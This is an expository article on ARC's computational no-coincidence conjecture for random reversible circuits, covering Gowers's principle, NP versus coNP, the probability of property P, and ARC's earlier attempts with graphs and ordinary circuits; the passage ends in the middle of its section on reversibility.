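# The No-Coincidence Conjecture for Random Reversible Circuits and Its Standing in Complexity Theory

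## What is a no-coincidence principle, and which ideas from complexity theory does it need?

A no-coincidence principle is a claim that every striking pattern in mathematics has a reason behind it. Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, named the idea and used it to explain why mathematicians trust many statements that nobody has proved. In February 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which turns the idea into a formal conjecture about circuits. The conjecture belongs to computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and other resources needed to solve them or to check their solutions. It is related to an old open question in that field, whether the classes NP and coNP are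 equal.

### Gowers's principle

Mathematicians are more confident of some unproved statements than others. According to Gowers, they are extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture (every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes) and a little less confident of the Riemann hypothesis, and they would not be unduly surprised if someone found a much faster way to factorise large integers. These judgments help researchers decide which statements are worth months of effort. But a mathematical statement is either true or false, so it is unclear what "probably true" could mean.

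One of Gowers's main examples is the normality of π. A number is normal if every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would among random digits, so each digit appears a tenth of the time and each pair a hundredth. Nobody has proved that π is normal, or even ruled out that all its digits are 0s and 1s from some point on. Gowers gives a two-step argument for the common belief that it is normal. First, if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias. Second, almost all the reasons he can imagine would make the bias plain within the first million digits, and those digits show no bias. The first step is an instance of his no-coincidence principle, which holds that any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason.

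The principle depends heavily on what counts as "outrageous". ARC's example is an imaginary π in which 11% of the digits are 3s. A million random digits contain 100,000 3s on average, with a standard deviation of 300, so a count of 110,000 would lie 33 standard deviations from the mean. The real π has a run of six 9s starting at its 762nd decimal place. The chance of such a run so early is below one in a thousand, but people would also have noticed many other equally simple patterns had they appeared. Gowers finds the run surprising but does not think it demands an explanation. His rough test is that an event needs a reason if it was very unlikely given prior expectations and has a very simple description.

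Gowers admits that the second step of the argument about π is weaker. The number $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, and anyone who computed only twelve decimal places would take it for a whole number. It comes so close because it has a natural series expansion that begins $640320^3 + 744$ and continues with tiny terms. So a pattern can have a good reason and still break off late. A failure of normality in π would instead require a pattern that starts only after trillions of patternless digits, and Gowers finds it very hard to imagine a reason for that.

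On this view, we call a statement probably true because failures of this kind would need an explanation, and such explanations are rare. The lack of a reason can also leave nothing on which to base a proof. As an example of a true but unprovable statement, Freeman Dyson told the website Edge that the digits of a power of two, written backwards, never form a power of five. His reason was that the digits of large powers of two look random.

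Gowers bases his principle on mathematical experience rather than proof, restricts it to "natural" statements without fully defining "natural", and ends by calling its success mysterious. In *Opinion 90*, Doron Zeilberger described the belief that every coincidence has a reason as unproved, unprovable and taken for granted by most mathematicians. The philosophical paper *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* reserves "coincidence" for combinations of facts that have no common explanation, whether or not they are surprising, whereas Gowers's principle concerns apparent coincidences, which stop looking like coincidences when someone finds the reason.

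### A reason need not be a proof

Under Gowers's principle, a reason must exist, but it need not be a proof. ARC describes a reason as something a person could say to make a listener see why the fact holds, and gives Chebyshev's bias as an example.

In 1853 the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes of the form $4n+3$ seem to outnumber primes of the form $4n+1$. The $4n+3$ primes are usually ahead, even though the ratio of the two counts tends to 1. Granville and Martin's *Prime Number Races* gives the counts up to 100,000 as 4,808 primes of the form $4n+3$ and 4,783 of the form $4n+1$. The $4n+1$ primes first take the lead at 26,861, lose it at the next prime, 26,863, and do not lead again until 616,841. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that they retake the lead infinitely often, but they seldom hold it for long.

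Granville and Martin trace the bias to the squares of primes. Riemann's method for counting primes also counts their powers, giving each square $p^2$ half the weight of a prime. This weighted total splits evenly between the two forms, apart from fluctuations. Every odd square has the form $4n+1$, so the squares add weight to that side only, and the primes on that side must fall short by about half the number of primes up to $\sqrt{x}$, or roughly $\sqrt{x}/\ln x$. For $x = 10{,}000$ this gives a gap of 11, and the true gap is 10. For $x = 100{,}000$ it gives 27, and the true gap is 25. At 50,000 the fit is poor (21 against 34) because the fluctuations are about as large as the bias.

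Most people who follow this argument will feel that they know why the bias exists, but the argument is not a proof. *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence* (Hayani, 2025) reviews the known results. In 1994, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak showed that the $4n+3$ primes lead about 99.59% of the time, on a logarithmic scale that gives each $x$ the weight $1/x$. They assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which places the zeros of certain functions on a single line, and that the heights of those zeros satisfy no linear relation with rational coefficients. Hayani and, independently, Arshay Sheth removed the second assumption, but for a different count, in which each prime $p$ has weight $1/\sqrt{p}$. Although the bias has had a good explanation for decades, every proof of it is still conditional because the generalised Riemann hypothesis remains unproved.

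### Why ARC wanted a formal version

ARC's interest comes from neural networks. A trained network such as GPT-4 has far lower loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) on its training data than a network with random weights, which is very surprising for a large collection of numbers. ARC is looking for explanations of this in terms of the network's internal structure. It hopes to feed these explanations, which humans need not be able to understand, into algorithms that detect when a network produces an output by an unusual mechanism, or that estimate the probability of rare failures. The plan only works if such explanations exist, and ARC is confident that they do because it believes all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation. Some people its researchers talked to shared this belief and others didn't, and the principle was hard to debate because it was informal. A formal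 conjecture could turn out to be false, in which case, ARC writes, it might change its research direction.

ARC made the principle formal by replacing "an outrageous coincidence" with a very improbable property of a circuit, and "a reason" with a short string of bits that a fast algorithm can check.

### Circuits and reversible gates

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates that computes with bits. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its input. The circuit for "x and not y" has two gates and outputs 1 only when x = 1 and y = 0. The size of a circuit is roughly its number of gates. A circuit with $n$ input bits has $2^n$ possible inputs, so even a small circuit with 100 input bits has far too many to try them all.

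A gate is reversible if different inputs always give different outputs, so that the output determines the input. AND fails this test, since 00, 01 and 10 all produce 0. Three standard gates pass it:

| Gate | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | flips its one bit | 0 becomes 1 |
| CNOT (controlled NOT) | flips the second bit if the first is 1 | 10 becomes 11 |
| Toffoli | flips the third bit if the first two are both 1 | 110 becomes 111 |

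Each of these gates undoes itself when applied twice. A circuit built only from reversible gates is a reversible circuit, and it permutes its inputs, so every string of bits is the output of exactly one input. Anyone who has the circuit can compute the inverse permutation by running the gates in reverse order. Reversible circuits can still carry out any Boolean computation, using Toffoli gates, NOT gates and some spare wires. If the third wire of a Toffoli gate starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and AND and NOT together are enough to compute any Boolean function.

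### NP, coNP and completeness

Complexity theorists count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some polynomial in the length of the input. Long multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers is efficient because it takes about $n^2$ steps, but trying all $2^n$ inputs of a circuit is not.

Often a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Gowers gives the example of splitting 35,873,023 into its two prime factors, which is tedious by hand, though anyone given 5,347 and 6,709 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. The class NP formalizes this idea for yes-or-no questions. A polynomial-time verifier is an efficient algorithm that reads a problem instance and an advice string, then accepts or rejects. A problem is in NP if it has a polynomial-time verifier that accepts at least one polynomial-length advice string when the answer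 is yes and rejects every string when the answer is no.

The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula true. The formula "(x or y) and (not x or not y)" is satisfiable, and the assignment x = true, y = false is the advice string. The formula "x and not x" is unsatisfiable. Circuit-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some input makes a given circuit output 1.

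The class coNP contains the problems whose no-answers, rather than yes-answers as in NP, have short checkable proofs. For example, "Does this circuit output 0 on every input?" is in coNP because a single input on which the circuit outputs 1 proves that the answer is no. When the answer is yes, there is no obvious short proof.

A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other NP problem can be efficiently translated into it with the answers preserved, which makes it as hard as any problem in the class. Satisfiability and Circuit-SAT are NP-complete, and the complementary question of whether a circuit always outputs 0 is coNP-complete in the same sense. A problem is coNP-hard if every coNP problem can be translated into it in this way, whether or not it is in coNP itself. If any coNP-complete problem also had short proofs for its yes-answers, every problem in coNP would have them, and NP and coNP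 would be equal.

Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are not equal. If they were, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate that all $2^n$ assignments fail, and it is hard to see why one should always exist. The methods for producing such certificates that researchers have been able to analyse have done badly. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, a widely used method for showing formulas unsatisfiable, needs exponentially many steps on formulas stating that $n+1$ pigeons fit into $n$ holes with no sharing. A cleverer method might still always succeed. Gowers calls the equality of NP and coNP an extraordinary consequence and uses it to argue that factorising is probably not NP-complete. The question "does this number have a factor below $k$?" has short proofs for both answers, since a full list of prime factors settles it either way, so if it were NP-complete,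 the two classes would be equal. A proof that NP and coNP differ seems far off, because it would also show that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from NP.

This belief is in tension with the no-coincidence principle. If NP and coNP differ, infinitely many circuits output 0 on every input but have no short proof of this, yet Gowers expects surprising facts to have reasons. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) draws on his account of mathematical practice to show how strange that practice looks given complexity theory's results about proofs. ARC avoids the difficulty by asking for less than a proof and letting its verifier make mistakes on a small share of random circuits.

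### Every instance or most instances

NP and coNP are defined in the worst case, which means the verifier must be right about every instance. An average-case claim is about instances drawn at random from a stated distribution, and it allows some exceptions.

The gap between the two can be very wide. Deciding whether the vertices of a graph can be coloured with three colours, so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, is NP-complete. But suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair of vertices is joined. Four vertices that are all joined to one another rule out a three-colouring, and any given four are joined in this way with probability $1/64$. A graph with 4,000 vertices can be divided into 1,000 separate groups of four, and the chance that none of them is fully joined is $(63/64)^{1000}$, about one in seven million. An algorithm that looks for such a group and answers "no"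 when it finds one will therefore settle nearly every random graph of this size, though it makes no progress on the hard ones. This result depends on the distribution, because the same search would usually find nothing in graphs with far fewer edges.

ARC's conjecture combines a worst-case requirement on the verifier with an average-case one. The worst-case requirement is that every circuit with the improbable property has an advice string the verifier accepts. The average-case requirement is that 99% of random circuits have no such string.

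### Two notions from cryptography

Cryptography depends on average-case hardness, since a cipher that is hard to break only for a few unusual keys protects nobody.

A one-way function is easy to compute, but any polynomial-time algorithm given its output on a random input has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large random primes is a well-known candidate, although nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

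A pseudorandom permutation is a family of efficiently computable permutations, one for each secret key. When the key is chosen at random, no polynomial-time observer who chooses inputs and sees the outputs can tell the resulting permutation from a truly random one. Designers of block ciphers such as AES, which scramble data in fixed-length blocks, aim for this behaviour.

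## What exactly does the conjecture claim?

The conjecture is about reversible circuits on $3n$ wires, where $n$ can be any positive whole number. It claims that there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, the verifier, that reads such a circuit $C$ together with an advice string $\pi$ and meets two requirements:

- **Worst case:** for every circuit $C$ with property P, some $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ makes $V$ accept.
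- **Average case:** for 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, no such $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

Each requirement is trivial to meet on its own. An algorithm that accepts everything meets the worst-case requirement, and one that rejects everything meets the average-case requirement.

### Property P

A circuit has property P when no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. For $n = 1$, the circuit has three wires. A single NOT gate on the third wire has property P because it turns every final 0 into a 1. A Toffoli gate lacks it because it sends 000 to 000, which makes 000 a violating input.

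One violating input is enough to show that a circuit lacks P. Confirming by brute force that a circuit has P means running it on all $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ runs for $n = 100$. A circuit has P exactly when its inverse does, because if $x$ is a violating input of $C$, then $C(x)$ is a violating input of the inverse circuit, and vice versa.

### The verifier and the advice string

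The same $V$ has to work for every $n$ and every circuit, but $\pi$ can be different for each circuit. In complexity theory, "advice" usually means a string that depends only on the length of the input, unlike $\pi$. *On the computational complexity of finding hard tautologies* (2012) uses the word in the usual way. Most complexity theorists would call $\pi$ a certificate or a witness.

The conjecture only requires $\pi$ to exist, so it does not matter how hard $\pi$ is to find. ARC believes the conjecture is probably still true if the length of $\pi$ has to be quasi-linear, meaning proportional to the size of the circuit up to logarithmic factors.

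Ideally, $\pi$ would point to some structure in the circuit that explains why P holds. The formal statement is weaker, as ARC acknowledges, because a verifier could meet both requirements while using $\pi$ in a way that has no natural interpretation as an explanation. ARC thinks of a good $\pi$ as compelling evidence that the circuit may have P, but $\pi$ need not be a proof. $V$ can accept $\pi$ for a circuit that lacks P, as long as this happens for few random circuits.

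The conjecture can also be stated without mentioning advice. For any verifier $V$, the set of circuits that $V$ accepts with at least one polynomial-length $\pi$ is in NP by definition. The conjecture is therefore equivalent to the claim that some set in NP contains every circuit with property P and at most 1% of random reversible circuits.

### What counts as a random circuit

ARC thinks the choice of distribution probably matters little, as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their bits well. In a footnote, it suggests one concrete distribution, over circuits with $n^2$ layers. Each layer randomly divides the $3n$ wires into $n$ groups of three and applies one gate to each group. Each gate is chosen uniformly at random from the $8! = 40{,}320$ bijections on three-bit strings. For $n = 10$, this gives a circuit with 30 wires, 100 layers and 1,000 gates. The footnote cites *Pseudorandomness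 Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025) by Gay and colleagues for earlier work on random circuits of this general kind.

The set of gates does matter, however. A commenter on ARC's post pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always sends the all-zeros string to itself, which would make the conjecture trivially true. $V$ could ignore $\pi$, run the circuit on the all-zeros input, and accept if the output was not all zeros. This test would accept every circuit with P and reject every random Toffoli circuit. ARC's distribution avoids the problem because a random three-bit bijection sends 000 to 000 only one time in eight.

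Taken literally, the average-case requirement applies only to circuits that the distribution can produce. A verifier can easily recognise a circuit with the wrong number of layers or with gates of the wrong size, and it can accept every such circuit without reading $\pi$. This satisfies the worst-case requirement for those circuits and does not affect the average-case one. The difficulty therefore lies entirely in circuits with exactly ARC's shape, where $V$ must accept the ones with P and reject nearly all the others.

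### How unlikely property P is

Researchers conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations once their depth reaches $n$, up to logarithmic factors. ARC's circuits are deeper than that, so ARC estimates the probability of P by treating a random circuit as if it were a truly random permutation of the $2^{3n}$ strings of $3n$ bits.

Under this assumption, each input that ends in $n$ zeros has a random output, and the output ends in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs, so the expected number of violating inputs is $2^{2n} \times 2^{-n} = 2^n$. Property P requires that there be none at all. If the outputs were independent, the probability of this would be

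$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

The approximation holds because $(1-2^{-n})^{2^n}$ is close to $1/e$, and the left-hand side is that quantity raised to the power $2^n$.

The outputs are not quite independent, since a permutation cannot send two inputs to the same place. An exact count replaces the product with a ratio of binomial coefficients:

$$\binom{2^{3n}-2^{2n}}{2^{2n}} \Big/ \binom{2^{3n}}{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n-1}.$$

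For large $n$ the exact probability is thus smaller than $e^{-2^n}$ by a factor of about $e$, which makes no difference at this scale.

For $n = 10$, which gives a circuit with only 30 wires, the estimate is $e^{-1024}$, or roughly $10^{-445}$. A million random digits contain 110,000 3s with a probability of roughly $e^{-540}$, so P is a much greater coincidence than the hypothetical bias in π.

### Would any circuit have P by chance?

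Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, wrote in the discussion of the post that ARC chose P to be so unlikely that no circuit at all should have it by chance. This is much stronger than saying that a single random circuit should not have it because, as he pointed out, a very improbable event can still happen by chance if it has enough opportunities. For example, if it takes ten bits to specify a possibility, there are 1,024 possibilities, and an event with a 1% chance should happen for about ten of them without any special reason.

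ARC's post does not include a count of circuits to support this, but the count follows from the distribution. There are $(3n)!/(6^n\, n!)$ ways to sort $3n$ wires into $n$ groups of three: $(3n)!$ orderings of the wires, divided by the $6^n$ orderings within the groups and the $n!$ orderings of the groups themselves. There are then $40{,}320^n$ ways to choose the gates. The number of bits needed to specify a whole circuit is therefore

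$$n^2\left[\log_2\frac{(3n)!}{6^n\,n!} + n\log_2 40{,}320\right].$$

The probability of P, $e^{-2^n}$, is approximately $2^{-1.44 \times 2^n}$, so P has about $1.44 \times 2^n$ bits of improbability. If specifying a circuit takes more bits than that, some circuits should have P by chance.

| $n$ | Gates | Bits to specify a circuit | Bits of improbability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 21,300 | 1,477 |
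| 15 | 3,375 | 75,800 | 47,300 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 92,700 | 94,500 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 186,100 | 1,512,800 |

At $n = 10$, if we treat every circuit as a separate random permutation, we expect about $2^{19{,}800}$ circuits to have P for no reason. They would be a minute fraction of all circuits, but Hilton's claim fails at this size. The expected number first drops below one at $n = 16$, where it is around $2^{-1{,}800}$. It then shrinks very quickly, because $2^n$ grows much faster than the number of bits in the circuit, which grows roughly as $n^3 \log n$.

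Small cases are not a problem for the conjecture, because $V$ can try every input. For $n \le 15$ there are at most $2^{30}$ of them, about a billion. This bound is fixed, so $V$ still runs in polynomial time.

Brute force also works for circuits with many more layers than ARC's. At any $n$, some of these should have P by chance once their descriptions reach about $1.44 \times 2^n$ bits. But the time $V$ may take grows with the size of the circuit. For a circuit this large, the number of relevant inputs, $2^{2n}$, is less than the square of the description length, so $V$ can run them all in time roughly cubic in that length. Under the random-permutation assumption, then, a circuit should have P by chance only if it is large enough for $V$ to check P directly.

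### Circuits that have P for a reason

Some circuits have P at every $n$, so the random-permutation assumption cannot hold for every circuit. ARC's example is a circuit of $3n$ parallel NOT gates, which flips every bit. It turns an input ending in $n$ zeros into an output ending in $n$ ones, so it has no violating inputs. This is not a coincidence, since the circuit diagram shows why it happens.

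A circuit of ARC's shape computes the same permutation if every gate in the first layer flips its three bits and every later gate does nothing. A random circuit takes this form with probability $40{,}320^{-n^3}$, which is larger than $e^{-2^n}$ for $n \geq 16$. This circuit alone therefore makes the true probability of P higher than the estimate. ARC acknowledges the discrepancy and attributes it to modeling circuits as random permutations.

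The conjecture depends on this discrepancy. For $n \ge 16$, a fraction $e^{-2^n}$ of all circuits is less than one circuit. If the estimate were correct, no circuit would have P, so a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture. The research notes *refuting NCP* raise this difficulty and record the answer that the estimate is heuristic and that the true probability is not supposed to be so low. The conjecture concerns the circuits for which the heuristic estimate fails, and claims that $V$ can recognise whatever makes it fail.

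P arises much more often from a less extreme structure than the all-NOT circuit, in which one of the last $n$ wires always ends with the opposite of its starting value, whatever the values on the other wires. An input ending in $n$ zeros has a 0 on that wire, so the output has a 1 there and cannot end in $n$ zeros. A circuit has this structure if, in every layer, the gate on that wire either preserves or flips its bit regardless of the other two, and the total number of flips is odd. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 1,152 (one in 35) treat a given wire this way. The number of flips is odd half the time, so a random circuit has this structure on a given wire with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 35^{-n^2}$. At $n = 16$ that is about $2^{-1{,}314}$, while the random-permutation estimate for P is about $2^{-94{,}500}$.

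This structure also shows how $V$ could use $\pi$. The advice string specifies the wire. $V$ follows that wire through the layers and tries all eight inputs to each gate it meets, to check that the bit on the wire depends only on its previous value. It accepts if this holds at every gate and the number of flips is odd. This is fast and never leads to a false acceptance. A verifier for the full conjecture would also need to recognise every other kind of structure that can produce P, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

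### The two readings of "99%"

The average-case requirement is ambiguous. It could mean that $V$ has no acceptable advice for 99% of all random circuits, or for 99% of the random circuits for which P fails. Glauber De Bona, a computer scientist, raised this in a comment on ARC's post, observing that $V$ cannot reject every random circuit if some of them have P, because it must accept those to meet the worst-case requirement.

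To compare the readings, let $\alpha$ be the share of random circuits that have P. $V$ must accept all of these, so if it accepts at most 1% of all random circuits, the circuits it wrongly accepts make up at most $0.01 - \alpha$ of the total. This is less than 1% of the circuits that lack P, so a verifier that accepts at most 1% of all circuits also accepts at most 1% of those without P. De Bona notes this implication in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) and calls the version restricted to circuits without P the "weak" one. Conversely, a verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of the circuits without P accepts $0.01 + 0.99\alpha$ of all circuits, which exceeds 1% by less than $\alpha$.

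The readings differ when $\alpha$ is large. With $n = 1$, ARC's distribution produces a single random gate on three wires, and the gate has P if it sends the four strings ending in 0 to the four strings ending in 1. This happens with probability $4! \times 4!/8! = 1/70$, or about 1.4%. No verifier that accepts these circuits can reject 99% of all circuits, though brute force can easily reject every circuit that lacks P. This doesn't count against the conjecture, which is about what happens as $n$ grows. Another commenter on ARC's post noted that if exactly 1% of circuits in a distribution had P, $V$ would have to reject every circuit without P, which would be as hard as proving NP = coNP. The reply was that ARC has natural distributions in mind, and expects circuits with P to be exceptionally rare in them.

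Hilton replied to De Bona that the two readings are equivalent if the share of circuits with P tends to zero. He thinks this is very likely, and calls it a very weak consequence of the conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations. If the share did not tend to zero, he wrote, P would no longer count as an outrageous coincidence and ARC would probably have to abandon the no-coincidence conjecture. He is happy with either reading, but finds the one restricted to circuits without P a little more natural. *refuting NCP* gives a wording with that restriction, and its only other difference is that it places the zeros at the start of the string.

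Eric Neyman, also at ARC, guessed that P holds for an exponentially small fraction of circuits and that combinatorics could plausibly prove it, but said he had not worked through the mathematics. For such a proof, it is enough that the outputs on any two inputs are almost independent, which is a much weaker condition than full pseudorandomness. A verifier right at the 1% limit could still pass on one reading and narrowly fail on the other, but changing the 99% slightly removes the difference.

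### Why the verifier has to make mistakes

For the all-NOT circuit, the structure guarantees P. In other circuits, structure only makes P more likely. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits untouched and scrambles the other $2n$ bits with no discernible structure. Whether an input ending in $n$ zeros is a violating input then depends only on its middle $n$ bits, because the first $n$ bits have no effect on how the circuit scrambles the rest.

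So there are only $2^n$ separate chances for a violation, and each occurs with probability $2^{-n}$. On average one setting of the free bits leads to a violation, and the probability that none does is

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^n} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%.$$

The expected number of violating inputs is still $2^n$, as in a fully random permutation, because each bad setting of the free bits gives a violation with all $2^n$ settings of the untouched bits. But the violating inputs now come in blocks of $2^n$, and there are quite likely no blocks.

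The worst-case requirement means $V$ must accept the 37% of these circuits that have P. By assumption, no further structure distinguishes them from the other 63%. ARC concludes that knowing the first $n$ bits are untouched should be enough for $V$ to accept, so $V$ will inevitably accept some circuits that lack P. This conclusion assumes that no short proof separates the two groups, but such a proof would exist if NP and coNP were equal.

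These mistakes account for almost none of the 1% allowance. Only 24 of the 40,320 gates leave a given wire unchanged and act on the other wires in a way that doesn't depend on its value. The probability that even the first wire of a random circuit meets only such gates through all $n^2$ layers is therefore $1{,}680^{-n^2}$, or about $10^{-323}$ for $n = 10$.

$V$ also has to accept circuits in which P is far less likely than 37%. Suppose a circuit leaves only $n - 10$ of the first $n$ bits untouched and scrambles the rest. There are now $2^{n+10}$ chances for a violation, so the expected number of bad settings is 1,024 and P has a probability of about $e^{-1024}$, or $2^{-1477}$. For large $n$, specifying such a circuit takes far more than 1,477 bits, so some of these circuits should have P by luck. If nothing else distinguishes the lucky ones, $V$ has to accept the whole group because of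 the untouched bits, and it will be wrong about nearly every circuit in the group.

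## Why does it concern reversible circuits?

Before ARC settled on reversible circuits, it tried the no-coincidence principle on graphs and then on two kinds of ordinary circuit. The principle was true for graphs, but for a reason that had little to do with coincidences. For ordinary circuits, the property that was meant to be an outrageous coincidence was common under natural distributions, and in one version $V$ could also test for it without advice.

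### Counting triangles

A random graph on three groups of $n$ vertices includes each of the $3n^2$ possible edges between different groups independently with probability $p = n^{-0.5}$. A triangle consists of one vertex from each group, with all three edges present. There are $n^3$ ways to choose the vertices, so the graph has $n^3p^3 = n^{1.5}$ triangles on average. The standard deviation is on the order of $n^{0.75}$.

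ARC counted a graph as an outrageous coincidence if it had at least $n^{1.75+\varepsilon}$ triangles for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, which is roughly $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ standard deviations above the mean. If the number of triangles followed a normal distribution, the chance of such an excess would be about $e^{-n^{2+2\varepsilon}}$, up to a constant in the exponent. Only $2^{3n^2}$ graphs exist on these vertices, so for large $n$ none should have that many triangles by chance. ARC later applied the same standard to property P.

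Such graphs nevertheless exist. With $n = 10{,}000$, a random graph has about 3 million edges and 1 million triangles, and $n^{1.75}$ is 10 million. Choosing 216 vertices from each group and joining every pair from different groups takes only 140,000 edges and produces 10.1 million triangles. A random graph contains all of those edges with probability $10^{-280{,}000}$, far larger than the $10^{-4{,}400{,}000}$ that a normal distribution would give for 10 million triangles. The estimate fails because it ignores structure, as it does for P.

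The advice string can point to the structure by naming a single vertex. Every triangle has exactly one vertex in the first group. If a graph has at least $n^{1.75+\varepsilon}$ triangles, by the pigeonhole principle one of the $n$ vertices in that group, $v$, lies in at least $n^{0.75+\varepsilon}$ of them. $V$ reads the edges once to mark the neighbours of $v$, and again to count the edges that join two marked vertices. Each such edge completes a triangle with $v$, so $V$ accepts if the count reaches $n^{0.75+\varepsilon}$. Both passes take time proportional to the number of edges.

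In a random graph, $v$ has about $np = n^{0.5}$ neighbours in each of the other two groups. These form about $n$ pairs, and a fraction $n^{-0.5}$ of the pairs have an edge, so $v$ lies in about $n^{0.5}$ triangles. $V$ wrongly accepts only if some vertex exceeds this number by a factor of $n^{0.25+\varepsilon}$. Chernoff bounds, which limit how far a sum of independent random bits strays from its mean, show that the probability of this is exponentially small in a power of $n$ for any one vertex, so the sum of the probabilities over all $n$ vertices still tends to zero. With $n = 10{,}000$, a typical vertex lies in about 100 triangles, while a graph with 10 million triangles must have a vertex in at least 1,000.

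The principle therefore holds for triangles, but the proof doesn't depend on the coincidence being outrageous. A graph with only $n^{1.5+\varepsilon}$ triangles is much less surprising, yet the same advice works because some vertex must lie in $n^{0.5+\varepsilon}$ of them.

$V$ can also do without the advice, even in linear time, if it may choose vertices at random. ARC restricted $V$ to linear time because a polynomial-time verifier could count all the triangles. The randomized verifier first accepts any graph in which some vertex has more than $10\sqrt{n}$ neighbours in another group, which almost never happens in a random graph. In the remaining graphs no vertex lies in more than $100n$ triangles, so any excess of triangles must be spread over many vertices. At least $n^{0.75+\varepsilon}/200$ vertices in the first group must each lie in at least $\tfrac{1}{2}n^{0.75+\varepsilon}$ triangles.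 A random sample of $n^{0.25}$ vertices will almost certainly include one of these. Checking the whole sample takes about $100n^{1.25}$ steps, which for large $n$ is fewer than the number of edges in any such graph.

Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with $k$ sides, in graphs whose $k$ groups of $n$ vertices form a cycle, with edges only between neighbouring groups. If the matrix $A_i$ has a 1 wherever an edge joins a vertex of group $i$ to a vertex of the next group, and a 0 elsewhere, then the number of polygons is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $A_1A_2\cdots A_k$. They also extended the result to the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant except that every term has a plus sign. Computing permanents is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. A quantity can thus be very hard to compute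 and still obey a simple no-coincidence principle. ARC concluded that these settings were not rich enough and moved on to circuits.

### Circuits with one output bit

Circuits can express a great deal of mathematics. For example, ARC describes a circuit that takes five numbers $k, p, q, a, b$ and outputs 1 if $p + q = 2k$ and $ab$ equals neither $p$ nor $q$. Goldbach's conjecture is then the statement that for every $k > 1$ there are $p$ and $q$ such that the circuit outputs 1 for all $a, b > 1$. Because a circuit has a fixed number of input bits, expressing the full conjecture requires a family of circuits, one for each size of number.

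ARC's first version of the conjecture used circuits with $n$ input bits and one output bit. The coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. A random function does this with probability $2^{-2^n}$, since there are $2^n$ inputs and the output on each is 1 with probability one half.

Random circuits, however, do not behave like random functions. In ARC's words, some of the most natural distributions "mostly consist of" circuits that always output 0 or always output 1. For example, suppose a circuit is built from layers of AND gates, each gate reads two random gates in the layer below, and the bottom layer is drawn at random from the input bits, their negations and the constants 0 and 1. On every input, half of the values available to the bottom layer are 1. A gate therefore outputs 1 with probability $1/4$ in the first AND layer, $1/16$ in the second, and $2^{-2^d}$ in layer $d$,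 provided the layers are so wide that the paths leading to a gate rarely meet. In the eighth layer this is $2^{-256}$. With 100 input bits there are $2^{100}$ inputs, so the chance that a given gate in that layer outputs 1 on at least one of them is at most $2^{-156}$. OR gates push the outputs towards 1 in the same way.

Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020), in *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines*, worked out which functions very wide random circuits and neural networks compute as their depth grows. Circuits made only of AND gates, or only of OR gates, end up computing a single function. Circuits of majority gates, which output the more common of their input values, become equally likely to compute any Boolean function if the inputs include the negations and constants described above. The results differ because a majority gate outputs 1 for exactly half of its possible inputs, whereas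 AND does so for a quarter and OR for three quarters.

A careful choice of gates can therefore keep random circuits from becoming constant. But ARC noticed that this version of the conjecture would still be too easy to satisfy. $V$ could run the circuit on seven inputs and accept if it output 1 every time, without using any information about how the circuit works. Every circuit that always outputs 1 passes, while a random function passes with probability $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%, which is within the 1% allowance. The test can also accept circuits that output 0 on only a few inputs, but these make up a tiny share of a distribution that behaves like random functions.

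### Circuits with many output bits

ARC next considered circuits with $2n$ input bits and $n$ output bits. The coincidence here is that the circuit never outputs the all-zeros string. For a random function, the estimate is the same as for P. About $2^n$ inputs should produce that string, and the chance that none does is about $e^{-2^n}$.

Running the circuit on a few inputs no longer helps. To reject 99% of random functions by finding an all-zeros output, $V$ would need to try about $4.6 \times 2^n$ inputs. With $n = 100$, a billion trials would have about a $10^{-21}$ chance of finding one.

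The tendency of random circuits to become constant is still a problem, though. If every output bit is stuck at 0, as in a deep circuit of AND gates, the circuit always outputs all zeros and the coincidence never happens. If each output bit is instead stuck at 0 or 1 independently with equal probability, the circuit avoids the all-zeros string with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, so the "coincidence" is close to certain.

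### What reversibility changes

A reversible circuit cannot become constant, however deep it is. It computes a permutation, so it produces every string exactly once across all inputs. Half of all strings have a 1 on any given wire, so each output wire carries a 1 on exactly half of the inputs. Reversible gates lose no information, unlike AND gates, which lose information that further layers cannot recover.

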